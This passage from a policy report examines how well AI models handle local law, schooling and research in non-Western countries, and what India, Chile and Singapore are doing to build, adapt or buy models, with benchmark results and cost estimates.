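English law gives the whole of a small estate to the widow. Chinese courts normally divide it equally among the widow, son and daughter. Under the Islamic rules that Saudi courts apply, the widow takes an eighth, and the son takes twice as much of the rest as the daughter. If a model applied English law to a question from a son in Riyadh, its answer would be that he inherits nothing.

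The last two rows show why the name of the country may not be enough to identify which inheritance law applies. India has different inheritance laws for different religious communities, and Nigeria has statutes, Islamic law and many local customary laws. In such countries a model needs information about the family before it can answer.

### Islamic inheritance

*MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 inheritance cases in Arabic. In each case, a model has to work out which relatives inherit and which are blocked by a closer relative, give each heir a fraction, and adjust the fractions if they don't add up to one. For example, 1/2, 1/6 and 2/3 add up to 4/3, so each share is cut by a quarter, to 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2.

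Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 out of 1. The best open-weight model, Qwen3 32B, scored 0.437. Fanar, a Qatari model designed for Arabic, scored 0.328, and a version of it that looks up Islamic reference works scored 0.368.

The weaker models often gave shares to brothers or uncles when the dead man had a son, who blocks them from inheriting. Some models made a subtler mistake when the deceased left two parents and several half-sisters. The father blocks the sisters, but their existence still cuts the mother's share from a third to a sixth. These models correctly excluded the sisters but still gave the mother a third.

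Gemini's score may overstate how often a family could rely on it. The published scoring rule accepts any share within 0.1 of the correct fraction, so an answer of 1/4 would be marked correct when the true share is 1/6. Gemini also got the full list of heirs right in only 78% of cases. The answer key follows the majority opinion among Islamic jurists, but a country's courts may follow another opinion or a statute that changes the shares.

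### Exams and court papers in India

The best models outscore the best human candidates on multiple-choice law exams. Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (*Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, 2025) tested models on 6,218 questions from Indian exams. On the exam for new judges in Delhi, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 182.5 marks out of 200, compared with 162.7 for the top human candidates.

No model outscored the year's top candidate on written answers. Five Supreme Court advocates marked papers from the exam that lawyers must pass before they can file cases in that court, without knowing which came from a model. Across three papers, Gemini averaged 203 marks and the top candidate 228. They tied on professional ethics, but Gemini was 13 marks behind on procedure and 12 behind on leading cases. It left out precedents that decided the point, cited famous cases without saying why they mattered, and padded its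 answers. In a pilot on a fourth paper, which tests drafting, the examiner called Gemini's work "not evaluable" because it broke so many of the court's formatting rules.

The top candidate is a demanding standard, and the marking was uneven, with the advocates' scores for the same human paper on procedure ranging from 69 to 98. Most lawyers' work is also less exacting than Supreme Court practice. In Hemrajani (2025), *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, law students often rated models' drafts and lists of legal issues as equal to or better than a junior lawyer's. In legal research, though, the models frequently invented material.

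### American models on Chinese law

Chinese developers have no clear advantage in Chinese law. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, gave nine models the facts from 3,462 real judgments and had them write the reasoning and decision for each case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average for criminal, civil and administrative cases. The models were very good at naming the crime, with a best score of 0.977, but poor at citing the right statutes in civil cases, where Gemini scored 0.595 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 0.216.

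Alibaba's own researchers reached a similar result. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 850 questions that imitate real legal work, some involving confused clients who leave out important facts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned 69.7% of the marks and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 64.8%. No model earned more than 54% of the marks for citing statutes in case analysis, and several cited repealed laws. Some models drafted a lawsuit because the client asked for one, even though the client had no right to sue or had chosen the wrong court.

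Models that developers train specially on local law do better on narrow tasks than on broad ones.

| Task | Best general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labour law, 12 tasks | DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan, 0.61 | LaborLawLLM, 0.68 |
| Chinese criminal judgments | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.80 | LegalOne, 0.78 |
| Chinese civil judgments | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.73 | LegalOne, 0.66 |
| Chinese administrative judgments | Gemini 3 Pro, 0.68 | LegalOne, 0.57 |
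| Islamic inheritance | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.90 | Fanar-Sadiq, 0.37 |

The first row comes from *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026). Most of LaborLawLLM's lead in that row came from five tasks scored by accuracy or a similar measure, and GPT-4o beat it on five of the other seven. LegalOne came within 0.03 of Gemini on criminal cases, which is impressive for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

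India shows the same pattern. In *PROSLEX* (2026), InLegalBERT, a small model trained on Indian legal text, was best at naming the statute that applied to a case, but GPT-4 was stronger when the task required an explanation. Some local models are also built on foreign ones. Indian researchers made INLegalLlama, described in *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), by training Meta's Llama further on Indian legal documents.

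### Convincing answers with the wrong citation

Colombia provides the most detailed evidence on errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On written answers, no model scored above 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. This measure is strict, because a sound answer loses marks if it makes different points from the expert's. A legal team that read a sample of answers judged 42% of them useful to a practising lawyer.

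The citations are more worrying, because only 53.2% of the 5,140 that the researchers checked with an AI judge were correct. Another 45.2% cited a real law that did not support the point, and 1.6% cited a law that does not exist. A lawyer can catch an invented law with a quick search, but has to read a real one to discover that it is irrelevant. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while the weakest model got 23.1%.

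A reader cannot judge whether an answer is correct by how well it addresses the question, since the correlation between the two was only 0.08 across 11,055 written answers. Asking several models is not a reliable check either. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model. Voting may work better among a few strong models. In *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025), three American models voting together scored up to 92.7% and beat every other system in the study.

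The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these tests and probably make fewer mistakes. But the hardest questions in the Colombian test were mostly about exact facts, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 law on conciliation applied. Better reasoning does not let a model work out such facts if it never learned them.

### Judgments and statutes that models never see

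Some law is missing because courts do not publish it. Suppose courts decide 1,000 disputes over dismissals, and workers win half of them. If the courts publish 80% of the rulings for employers but only 40% of those for workers, the published record contains 400 defeats for workers and 200 victories. A model trained on it would learn that workers lose two cases in three, and a test built from the same rulings would score that mistake as correct. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this kind of bias in their collection, which comes from China's official website of published judgments.

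If the current text of a statute is behind a paywall, a model may learn the law from an old free copy, a news report or a law firm's summary. The paywall may also prevent the user from checking the answer. The usual remedy is to give the model the statute along with the question, but that requires an office that can afford the subscription. None of these studies measures how many errors paywalls cause, but the use of repealed laws in the Chinese test is the kind of error one would expect.

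Even a complete legal library is harder to use in a country with mixed legal traditions. An AI system relying on a Nigerian collection with every statute but no customary law would produce confident answers to many family disputes and get some wrong. Customary rules may exist mainly in elders' memories or scattered court records, so somebody would first have to write them down. Recording one village's version can make it look like the law of a whole region.

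Tests of national law also cover countries unevenly. Manrique and colleagues report that an earlier review of 41 legal benchmarks found six for Latin America, all about Brazil. They built their own test with 49 workshop volunteers, a legal team and three expert reviewers, and 93% of the questions were changed during expert review before being approved.

### Pupils, teachers and graders

Schoolwork was the leading use of Microsoft's free chatbot in most countries in 2024, and it tended to make up a larger share of use in poorer countries. Daepp and Slaughter found a rank correlation of −0.64 between schoolwork's share and income per person, compared with 0.69 for leisure. The pattern may only reflect that early users in poor countries were more often students than early users in rich ones. The schoolwork figures also describe students more than teachers, because the researchers counted teachers'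 work as paid work.

How much local knowledge a pupil needs depends on the subject. A pupil in Accra doesn't need any knowledge specific to Ghana to solve a quadratic equation, but revising for a national history exam requires the syllabus, the set books and a sense of what examiners consider a full answer. Takase and Honda's small Japanese model beat a much larger Qwen model on questions about Japan but not in mathematics, which suggests that the difference between subjects can be large.

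The quality of an AI tutor can depend on the language of instruction, even within one country. Tanzanian children generally learn in Swahili at primary school and in English at secondary school. Qwen3 32B was much weaker at mathematics in Swahili than in English, so younger pupils, who are less able to spot a mistake, would get the worse tutor. A school could close nearly half of that gap by choosing another free model, Gemma 3 27B.

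AI seems more reliable at ranking essays than at deciding which ones pass. The evidence is indirect and comes from the legal studies, which used AI judges to mark long answers in Spanish and Chinese and compared their marks with experts'. In Colombia, the judge's mark was within one point of the experts' on a 1-to-5 scale in 83% of cases, and the judge and the experts ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order. But the judge was about half a point stricter on average and rated only 8.8% of the answers useful, compared with the experts' 41.8%. A school could use such a grader to find the weakest essays in a class, but pupils near the pass mark would fail too often unless teachers first adjusted the scale.

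An AI grader that works for one kind of assignment may fail on another. When Shi and colleagues compared three AI graders with human experts on legal consultations, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.86 with the experts' and GPT-5.1's only 0.47, although the two graded case analysis equally well. All the answers came from models, and pupils' spelling mistakes and local expressions could confuse an AI grader in other ways.

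### The price of a Western baseline

American models appear in almost every part of these studies from other countries. Five of the nine models that Hu and colleagues compared are American. Alibaba's researchers used Gemini as their judge. Bouchekif and colleagues, most of whom work in Qatar, used Gemini to standardise the experts' explanations in their dataset. Manrique and colleagues relied on OpenAI models for much of their grading. Researchers include American models because a reviewer who has never heard of LegalOne can interpret its score only by comparing it with a familiar model's. Once most papers include GPT and Gemini, a paper without them also looks incomplete.

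A simple test costs little to run. Juvekar and colleagues spent less than $500 on all their model runs. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 1,000 questions with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each would cost $88. Local expertise costs much more. Shi and colleagues' legal experts spent an average of three hours on each of 850 questions, or about 2,550 hours in total, which would cost $25,500 at $10 an hour.

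Baselines become expensive when models carry out long tasks. Running 500 tasks like those in the software test DeepSWE, three times each, would cost about $20,000 with Claude Fable 5 and about $6,000 with the open-weight GLM-5.3. A laboratory in Córdoba or Kampala may be unable to afford either, and if reviewers ask for the newest model six months later, it has to pay again. A laboratory can avoid these fees by running an open-weight model itself, but then it needs the hardware. Bouchekif and colleagues needed a server with three graphics processors to run Qwen3 32B.

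Access is a smaller obstacle than the official lists of supported countries suggest. Anthropic does not serve China, but both Chinese legal studies report scores for Claude. A laboratory that uses a model through an intermediary can still lose access without warning.

Comparing models with Gemini also distorts what counts as success. An 8-billion-parameter model such as LegalOne looks second-best beside Gemini, but it may be the better choice for a court that cannot send confidential files to a foreign company. A comparison limited to models that a court could run itself would show this and cost less. Papers like these may also help the leading developers, since Google can learn from them for free where Gemini fails on Chinese or Colombian law. Whether Google uses them is unknown.

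### Who gets the paper or the dataset

Researchers at poorer institutions often email authors to ask for paywalled articles or unpublished data. In experiments, academics were less likely to send articles to people with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to people with German names. As AI assistants handle more email, they could repeat that bias.

AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, tested this with five models. Each model played a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people of the same academic rank. One person came from one of 32 Global North countries and the other from one of 80 Global South countries, as classified by a published list. The researchers tried every pair of countries in both orders, for three resources and four ranks, which made 307,200 prompts across the five models.

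| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models did the opposite of what the experiments with people would predict. They seem to have responded to poverty rather than to the label "Global South". If one Southern country was ten times richer than another, its odds of being chosen were nine to ten times lower. Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda won almost every time, while Qatar and Saudi Arabia usually lost. When the two countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of choosing the Southern person was 60% for Gemini, 48% for Claude and 35% for GPT-4o.

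The two small models favoured the North even at equal incomes. Small models like these can run on a laptop or phone without a subscription, so a researcher who cannot afford a large model might end up with one that disfavours colleagues in similar countries. Size may not be the cause, because the small models also came from different developers and had different training.

In a separate test with four people of different ranks, GPT-4o chose the doctoral student in all but one of about 1,567 decisions, and Gemini did so more than 93% of the time. Claude usually chose the doctoral student for articles and datasets, but the tenured professor for a CV. Hardly any model chose the undergraduate unless that person was listed first.

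The models were forced to choose, which limits what we can conclude from these numbers. In a pilot where each model received one request at a time, all five approved every request from every country. An article is easy to send to two people, so the bias would matter mainly for scarce things, such as a place in a laboratory, which the study did not test. Order also had a strong effect, with Llama picking whoever came first about 75% of the time. A preference for poor countries is also a crude way to help people in need, since a wealthy student from Kampala would usually be chosen over a poor one from Lisbon.

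### When a general model is enough

| | Law | Teaching | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| How local is the knowledge? | Very: statutes, courts and procedure | Mixed: syllabus and language are local, most mathematics is not | Methods are mostly shared, but evidence may be local |
| Who might notice an error? | An opposing lawyer or a judge, or nobody if the person has no lawyer | A teacher or examiner, often after the pupil has learned it | Reviewers, or others who repeat the work |
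| Who usually answers for it? | The lawyer who files the document | The school or exam board | The authors |

These arrangements vary by country, but all of them rely on a professional to mediate between the model and the person affected, as a clinician did in Nairobi's clinics. A pupil studying alone or a tenant asking a free chatbot about an eviction has no such protection.

A general model is good enough when the knowledge applies across countries or when a competent person will check the result. It can explain algebra, tidy a researcher's English or list the legal issues in a client's story. It needs local sources when the answer depends on an exact text, such as the current statute or this year's syllabus. Those sources reduce errors but don't eliminate them. Manrique and colleagues cite a study in which American legal research tools that look up the law still answered wrongly 17 to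 33% of the time.

Training a local model makes most sense for a narrow task that an office repeats thousands of times, such as matching police reports to sections of a criminal code, or for files that cannot leave the building. Sometimes the best local tool is conventional software. Bouchekif and colleagues used an ordinary inheritance calculator to produce the correct shares for their test. At a legal-aid office, a model could list the relatives mentioned in a family's account, a caseworker could check the list with the family, and the calculator could work out each heir's share.

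## Attempts to weaken the cycle

Governments, universities and volunteers outside the leading countries have tried to weaken almost every part of the cycle. India subsidises chips and new models. Singapore and a group of Latin American institutions adapt foreign open-weight models, and African researchers write their own tests. The Latin American model cost $550,000, while India has budgeted more than $1 billion.

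### Cheap chips in India

Public compute programs aim to weaken the link between revenue and computing power by paying part of the bill for developers with too few customers to afford chips. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹103.7 billion over five years, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. That is about $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. More than 40% of the budget is for compute, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

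Private data-centre companies supply the chips. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) reports that developers can choose from more than 38,000 at about ₹65 ($0.72) per chip-hour. World prices were $2.50 to $3 in early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. At these prices, a university team that needs 10,000 chip-hours would pay about $7,200 instead of at least $25,000.

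Developers have other complaints. A lease lasts at most seven days, which is risky for longer training runs. Many of the chips are better suited to running models than training them, and India's public AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, has had outages. The suppliers may also find customers who pay more. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October that the suppliers would probably sell capacity abroad.

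A few companies have received most of the money. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite the news site ThePrint's count of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Developers of large general models received 83% of the $142 million in subsidies through 16 of those approvals. Researchers and students received 0.8%, and some of them got ₹18, about the price of a packet of biscuits.

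Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, told Singh that India should concentrate its chips on a few strong players because large models benefit from scale. This is a fair argument about building models, since a large model can't be trained by splitting the chips into many small grants. But the subsidy could also keep researchers from emigrating the way Wolovick's students in Córdoba do, and small grants might help more with that. Doubling the researchers' share would cost about $1.1 million.

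It is hard to tell how much computing the money has bought. The government told parliament in August that it had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Dividing October's subsidy total by those hours gives about ₹1,370 an hour, about 20 times what users pay, so the two figures cannot cover the same grants. Spending has also been slow. By Takshashila's figures, the mission will have used less than a fifth of its budget by March 2027, three years into its five-year term.

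### Three regional models

National and regional models act on people's dependence on foreign suppliers. The three programmes below started from very different places.

| | Sarvam 105B | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Latam-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led from | India | Singapore | Chile |
| Base model | None | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B |
| Cost | $25–30 million for all the company's models | Paid by Singapore's National Research Foundation | $550,000 |
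| Test result | 18 on a general index, when the best models scored 42 (open) and 51 (closed) | First among open models under 200 billion parameters on a Southeast Asian test | 39.5% on regional knowledge, against 37.6% for Llama |
| Sign of use | More than 100 million interactions with the company's voice service | Commercial hosting | 891 on a download counter |

Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, trained its model from scratch. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts the company's public support at ₹2.47 billion, or $27 million. Elets eGov reports that the company planned to use 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, which is about 18 million chip-hours. The support equals ₹137 per chip-hour, close to the full price that India's data-centre companies had bid, so the state probably paid for nearly all the training compute.

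Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that Sarvam's previous model, adapted from one of Mistral's, scored 8 on the Intelligence Index. The new one scored 18 in April 2026. This was a large improvement for Sarvam, but still far below the scores of 42 for China's GLM-4.7 and 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The index uses English text, so it does not measure how well Sarvam's models work for Tamil speakers. Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model by early 2027, according to 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026).

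The interaction count comes from Sarvam's website and covers a voice service in 11 languages. It does not show how many people used the service. Public bodies have also signed up. India's identity-card authority, for example, plans to run Sarvam's software on its own computers in ten languages.

In November 2026 Sarvam announced that it would also host open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for customers, and critics asked why a company with public support was selling foreign models. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government found no misuse and that Sarvam said the service runs on chips it bought with private money. Hosting Chinese models in India keeps customers' data and hosting fees in the country. The offer also suggests that Sarvam expects some customers to prefer another company's model.

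Latam-GPT shows that adapting an existing model can cost little. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, led more than 60 institutions in gathering about 230 billion words, with permission, and training Llama further on them. The money came mainly from the Development Bank of Latin America and CENIA itself, according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily, which also says the small budget gives the model "no chance" against its largest competitors. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that later versions will use a $4.5 million supercomputer in northern Chile, so the next one will cost more.

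CENIA released LatamGPT's weights in June without test scores. Araujo's *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* therefore tests the model in Spanish against Llama and two newer, smaller models.

| Test | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: regional culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
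| MMLU-ProX: academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

The extra training produced about 2,000 more correct answers on CHOCLO but lowered performance on academic subjects by 16 points. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material, but cannot confirm it because CENIA has not released the version from before the final stage of training. The true gain may also be smaller than the CHOCLO results suggest. CENIA's project produced both CHOCLO and the model, so the questions and the training text may share sources. Google's Gemma did much better than CENIA's model on Trueque, whose questions people reviewed, with less than half as many parameters.

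In late July, LatamGPT's page on Hugging Face showed 891 downloads and 41 likes. Hospitals or ministries could be running copies that the download count misses, but few developers seem to be building on the model. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* explains that people will not move to a new model until its tools improve, and developers will not improve the tools until people move. LatamGPT is behind a free Google model on most tests, so it cannot easily attract either group.

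### Singapore's choice of a Chinese base

AI Singapore, a national research programme, builds SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Earlier versions were based on models from Meta and Google, but a switch to Alibaba's Qwen drew attention in November 2025 (TechNode, *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens. For SEA-LION, the model was trained on another 100 billion tokens in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3% of the original amount. Alibaba provided technical support, and AI Singapore supplied regional data and handled the evaluation.

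The resulting model runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*. It ranked first on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test suite, which is a good measure of the programme's aims but shows little about how the model compares on general work.

Singapore chooses the regional text, example answers and tests for SEA-LION, and nobody can take back the weights it has downloaded. It can also change suppliers. Another version of SEA-LION v4 uses Google's Gemma 3 and came fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. Because the data and tests work with any base model, Alibaba and Google have to compete for the programme, and a base that falls behind can be replaced within months.

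AI Singapore builds its SEA-LION models on foreign ones and inherits whatever it doesn't change. William Tjhi, who leads the work, said in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* that Gemma's tokenizer suited the region's languages better than those of other models. The newest SEA-LION uses Qwen's tokenizer unchanged, according to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, so the programme evidently decided that other qualities mattered more. Tjhi also said that the world's models reflect the outlook of either the American West Coast or China. By that account, replacing Llama with Qwen means starting from a Chinese outlook instead of an American one.

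That could matter in a region where several countries have territorial disputes with China. An older Qwen chat model strongly favoured China when Bladon and Bent asked it to judge such disputes. Further training may have removed this leaning from SEA-LION, but a high score for Tamil or Filipino does not show that it did. AI Singapore could check by asking the Gemma and Qwen versions the same questions about the South China Sea.

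### Data and tests that outlast a model

Araujo asks whether Latin America needs its own model, or whether its text and questions are the more lasting contribution. Newer models surpass an existing one within months, but a good collection of regional facts stays useful because developers can train any model on it or let the model look facts up while answering. In an earlier post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo adds that lookup is often cheaper than further training and is easier to keep up to date.

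Sahdev (2026) makes a similar case for India in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. The price of computing falls every year without public help, and today's chips will be nearly worthless in about eight years, but nobody will record India's dialects unless somebody pays for it. This argument is strong for a country that only wants better service in its languages, but weaker for one that wants to catch up, because the leaders also benefit from cheaper computing.

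If India publishes 10,000 hours of Maithili speech as open data, Google can train on it as easily as Sarvam can. Maithili speakers gain either way, so the data weakens the link between poor performance and low use. But it may also strengthen Google's position in India. A government can offer local developers the data first or charge foreign developers for it, but the models most people already use would then improve more slowly.

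Local tests are the cheapest remedy. At the rate Shi and colleagues' legal experts worked, writing 10,000 questions would take 30,000 hours and cost $300,000 at $10 an hour. Volunteers can also produce questions cheaply. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, built MasakhaNER, which tests whether a model can pick out the names of people, places and organisations in African-language news. Uppadhyay and colleagues credit such projects with Africa's large share of original tests, although each project covers only a few languages. Developers can no longer say they lack a test for Luo, but Masakhane cannot make them report their scores.

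### What companies promised in New Delhi

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are meant to supply that pressure. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Companies promised to publish anonymous, aggregated findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

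Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that Vaishnaw named Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket as Indian participants. It identifies the foreign signatories only as "leading frontier AI companies", which makes it hard to hold any one of them to the promise. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language commitment clear and the first of its kind, but notes that it is not binding.

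No signatory appears to have published a progress report by early December. Microsoft publishes figures on AI use, but it already did so before the summit. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track what companies do about this pledge and those from earlier summits.

Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India cite the pledge in their audit. Of the 219 languages they found in multilingual tests, 82 appear in only one benchmark, so nobody can check a surprising score against a second test. The scripts of Khmer, Burmese and Amharic appear in one to three benchmarks. A company could honour the pledge by adding one Hindi test or by reporting results in a hundred languages. The pledge would be useful if companies published a table with each new model that gives its score in every language, names the test and repeats the previous model's result.

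### Asking for access

A government can also try to secure access to the foreign models it needs. This targets the rules about who may use a model, and it costs little because nobody has to build anything. India asked to join Project Glasswing to get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the country could not wait for an answer. India had meanwhile learned to check critical code with other models that he estimated were 60 to 70% as capable as Mythos.

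The EU's experience with ENISA shows that such requests can succeed, but access granted this way is not guaranteed to last. A contract with Anthropic would not have helped any foreign customer during the June 2026 order, because the order bound Anthropic itself. Only a promise from the US government could have helped, and a later administration could withdraw it. India's fallback is the sounder part of its plan because it doesn't depend on US agreement.

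### Build, adapt or buy

Suppose a country of 50 million people has $60 million to spend over three years on AI for its public services. It expects 300 million queries a year, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

Building means repeating Sarvam's 18 million chip-hours, at $2.50 an hour, with 60 staff who each cost $60,000 a year.

Adapting is much cheaper. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Florez (2026), in *Latam GPT*, gives that model's size as 70 billion parameters and its training text as 300 billion tokens, which comes to 1.26 × 10²³ operations. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job takes about 87,500 chip-hours and costs $220,000. The country does two such jobs a year, allows for three attempts at each, and employs 30 people. (A job the size of SEA-LION's would cost only about $33,000.)

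Buying means sending every query to Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, with ten staff to manage it. The cost of answering queries with the country's own models is based on Featherless' *qwen-sea-lion-v4-32b-it* (2026), which lists prices of $0.41 and $1.97 per million tokens.

| Cost over three years, in millions of dollars | Build | Adapt | Buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 45.0 | 3.9 | 0 |
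| Staff | 10.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Answering 900 million queries | 1.3 | 1.3 | 25.2 |
| Left for data and tests | 2.9 | 49.4 | 33.0 |

Building uses almost the whole budget on one model, which would probably trail free ones by the time it was ready. Buying gives the most capable answers and leaves enough for 3.3 million hours of local work at $10 an hour. Adapting leaves the most money, but Latam-GPT's scores suggest that further training can make a model worse at everything except its speciality.

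The choice between adapting and buying depends on query volume and language. Adapting has $7.5 million more in fixed costs but saves about 2.7 cents a query, so it becomes cheaper above roughly 94 million queries a year. If the country's main language took three times as many tokens as English, the bill for Claude would rise to $76 million and exceed the budget, while the adapted model's would still be under $4 million.

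A sensible government would combine these approaches. It would first write the local tests, for a few hundred thousand dollars, and run several unmodified open-weight models on them. It would adapt a model only where the tests showed a gap that looking up local documents could not close. If it sent the hardest tenth of its queries to Claude and the rest to an open-weight model, answering all 900 million would cost about $3.6 million.

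### Sovereignty or adoption

The main argument for building is about power, which this calculation leaves out. Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan argues in Business Today's *Sarvam AI's Vivek Raghavan says Big Tech dumping free models* (2026) that India will become a "digital colony" if it doesn't build its own models, a warning repeated in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). American companies spend billions on models and give them away. He compares this to dumping, the sale of exports below cost to drive out local producers. He wants the government to be the first buyer of Indian models, because models that nobody uses will not improve fast enough.

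Raghavan's company would profit from that policy, but the problem is real. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month in India, according to 凤凰网. The low price helps students but makes it very hard for a local company to sell to them. A state purchase would bring Sarvam revenue at once. It is less certain that extra use would also improve its models, since that step of the loop has the weakest evidence.

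Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that India's government may ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. An air force has good reason to accept a weaker model that no foreign government can switch off, but a hospital has less reason because worse answers could harm its patients.

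*Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026), published by the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, argues by contrast that governments with high public debt have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost poorly. Grigorian argues that they would do better to govern well and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI productively. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) adds that tax breaks can leave the public with much of the risk while companies keep much of the return. It cites the example of a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and warns that countries may undercut one another with such offers.

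The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a cutoff is and how much a local model would help. Suppose losing foreign AI services for a few months would cost the country $400 million, and the chance of that is 5% a year. The expected loss is then $20 million a year. If a downloaded open-weight model prevented four fifths of the damage, a home-built model could save at most another $4 million a year, but building one costs about $15 million a year more than adapting an open-weight model. The chance of a cutoff would have to be nearly 20% a year for building to pay for itself as insurance.

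That result could change if the calculation counted the value of training engineers, who may go on to start companies. The case for building a model would also be much stronger if Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, because a country cannot develop the skills to build one in the same year it needs them. India, with 1.4 billion people, can reasonably pay to maintain those skills in case they are needed. A country with a thirtieth of India's population might do better to share that capacity with its neighbours, as Latin American countries have tried to do.

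Adoption also takes hard work. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) examines what, besides technical capability, helps and hinders the use of AI in the Global South. Such factors mattered at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool became much more useful once the clinics had coached their staff, with no change of model. India's mission has also had trouble getting from prototype to service. Its 11 national competitions have produced 62 prototypes, and public institutions have deployed 20 AI tools.

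When a ministry's staff widely adopt an AI product, the ministry becomes more dependent on the supplier, because thousands of nurses and clerks build their routines around that product. The ministry can limit this dependence by agreeing, while the service is still small, to a contract that gives it ownership of the local test questions, the staff's corrections and the instructions to the model.
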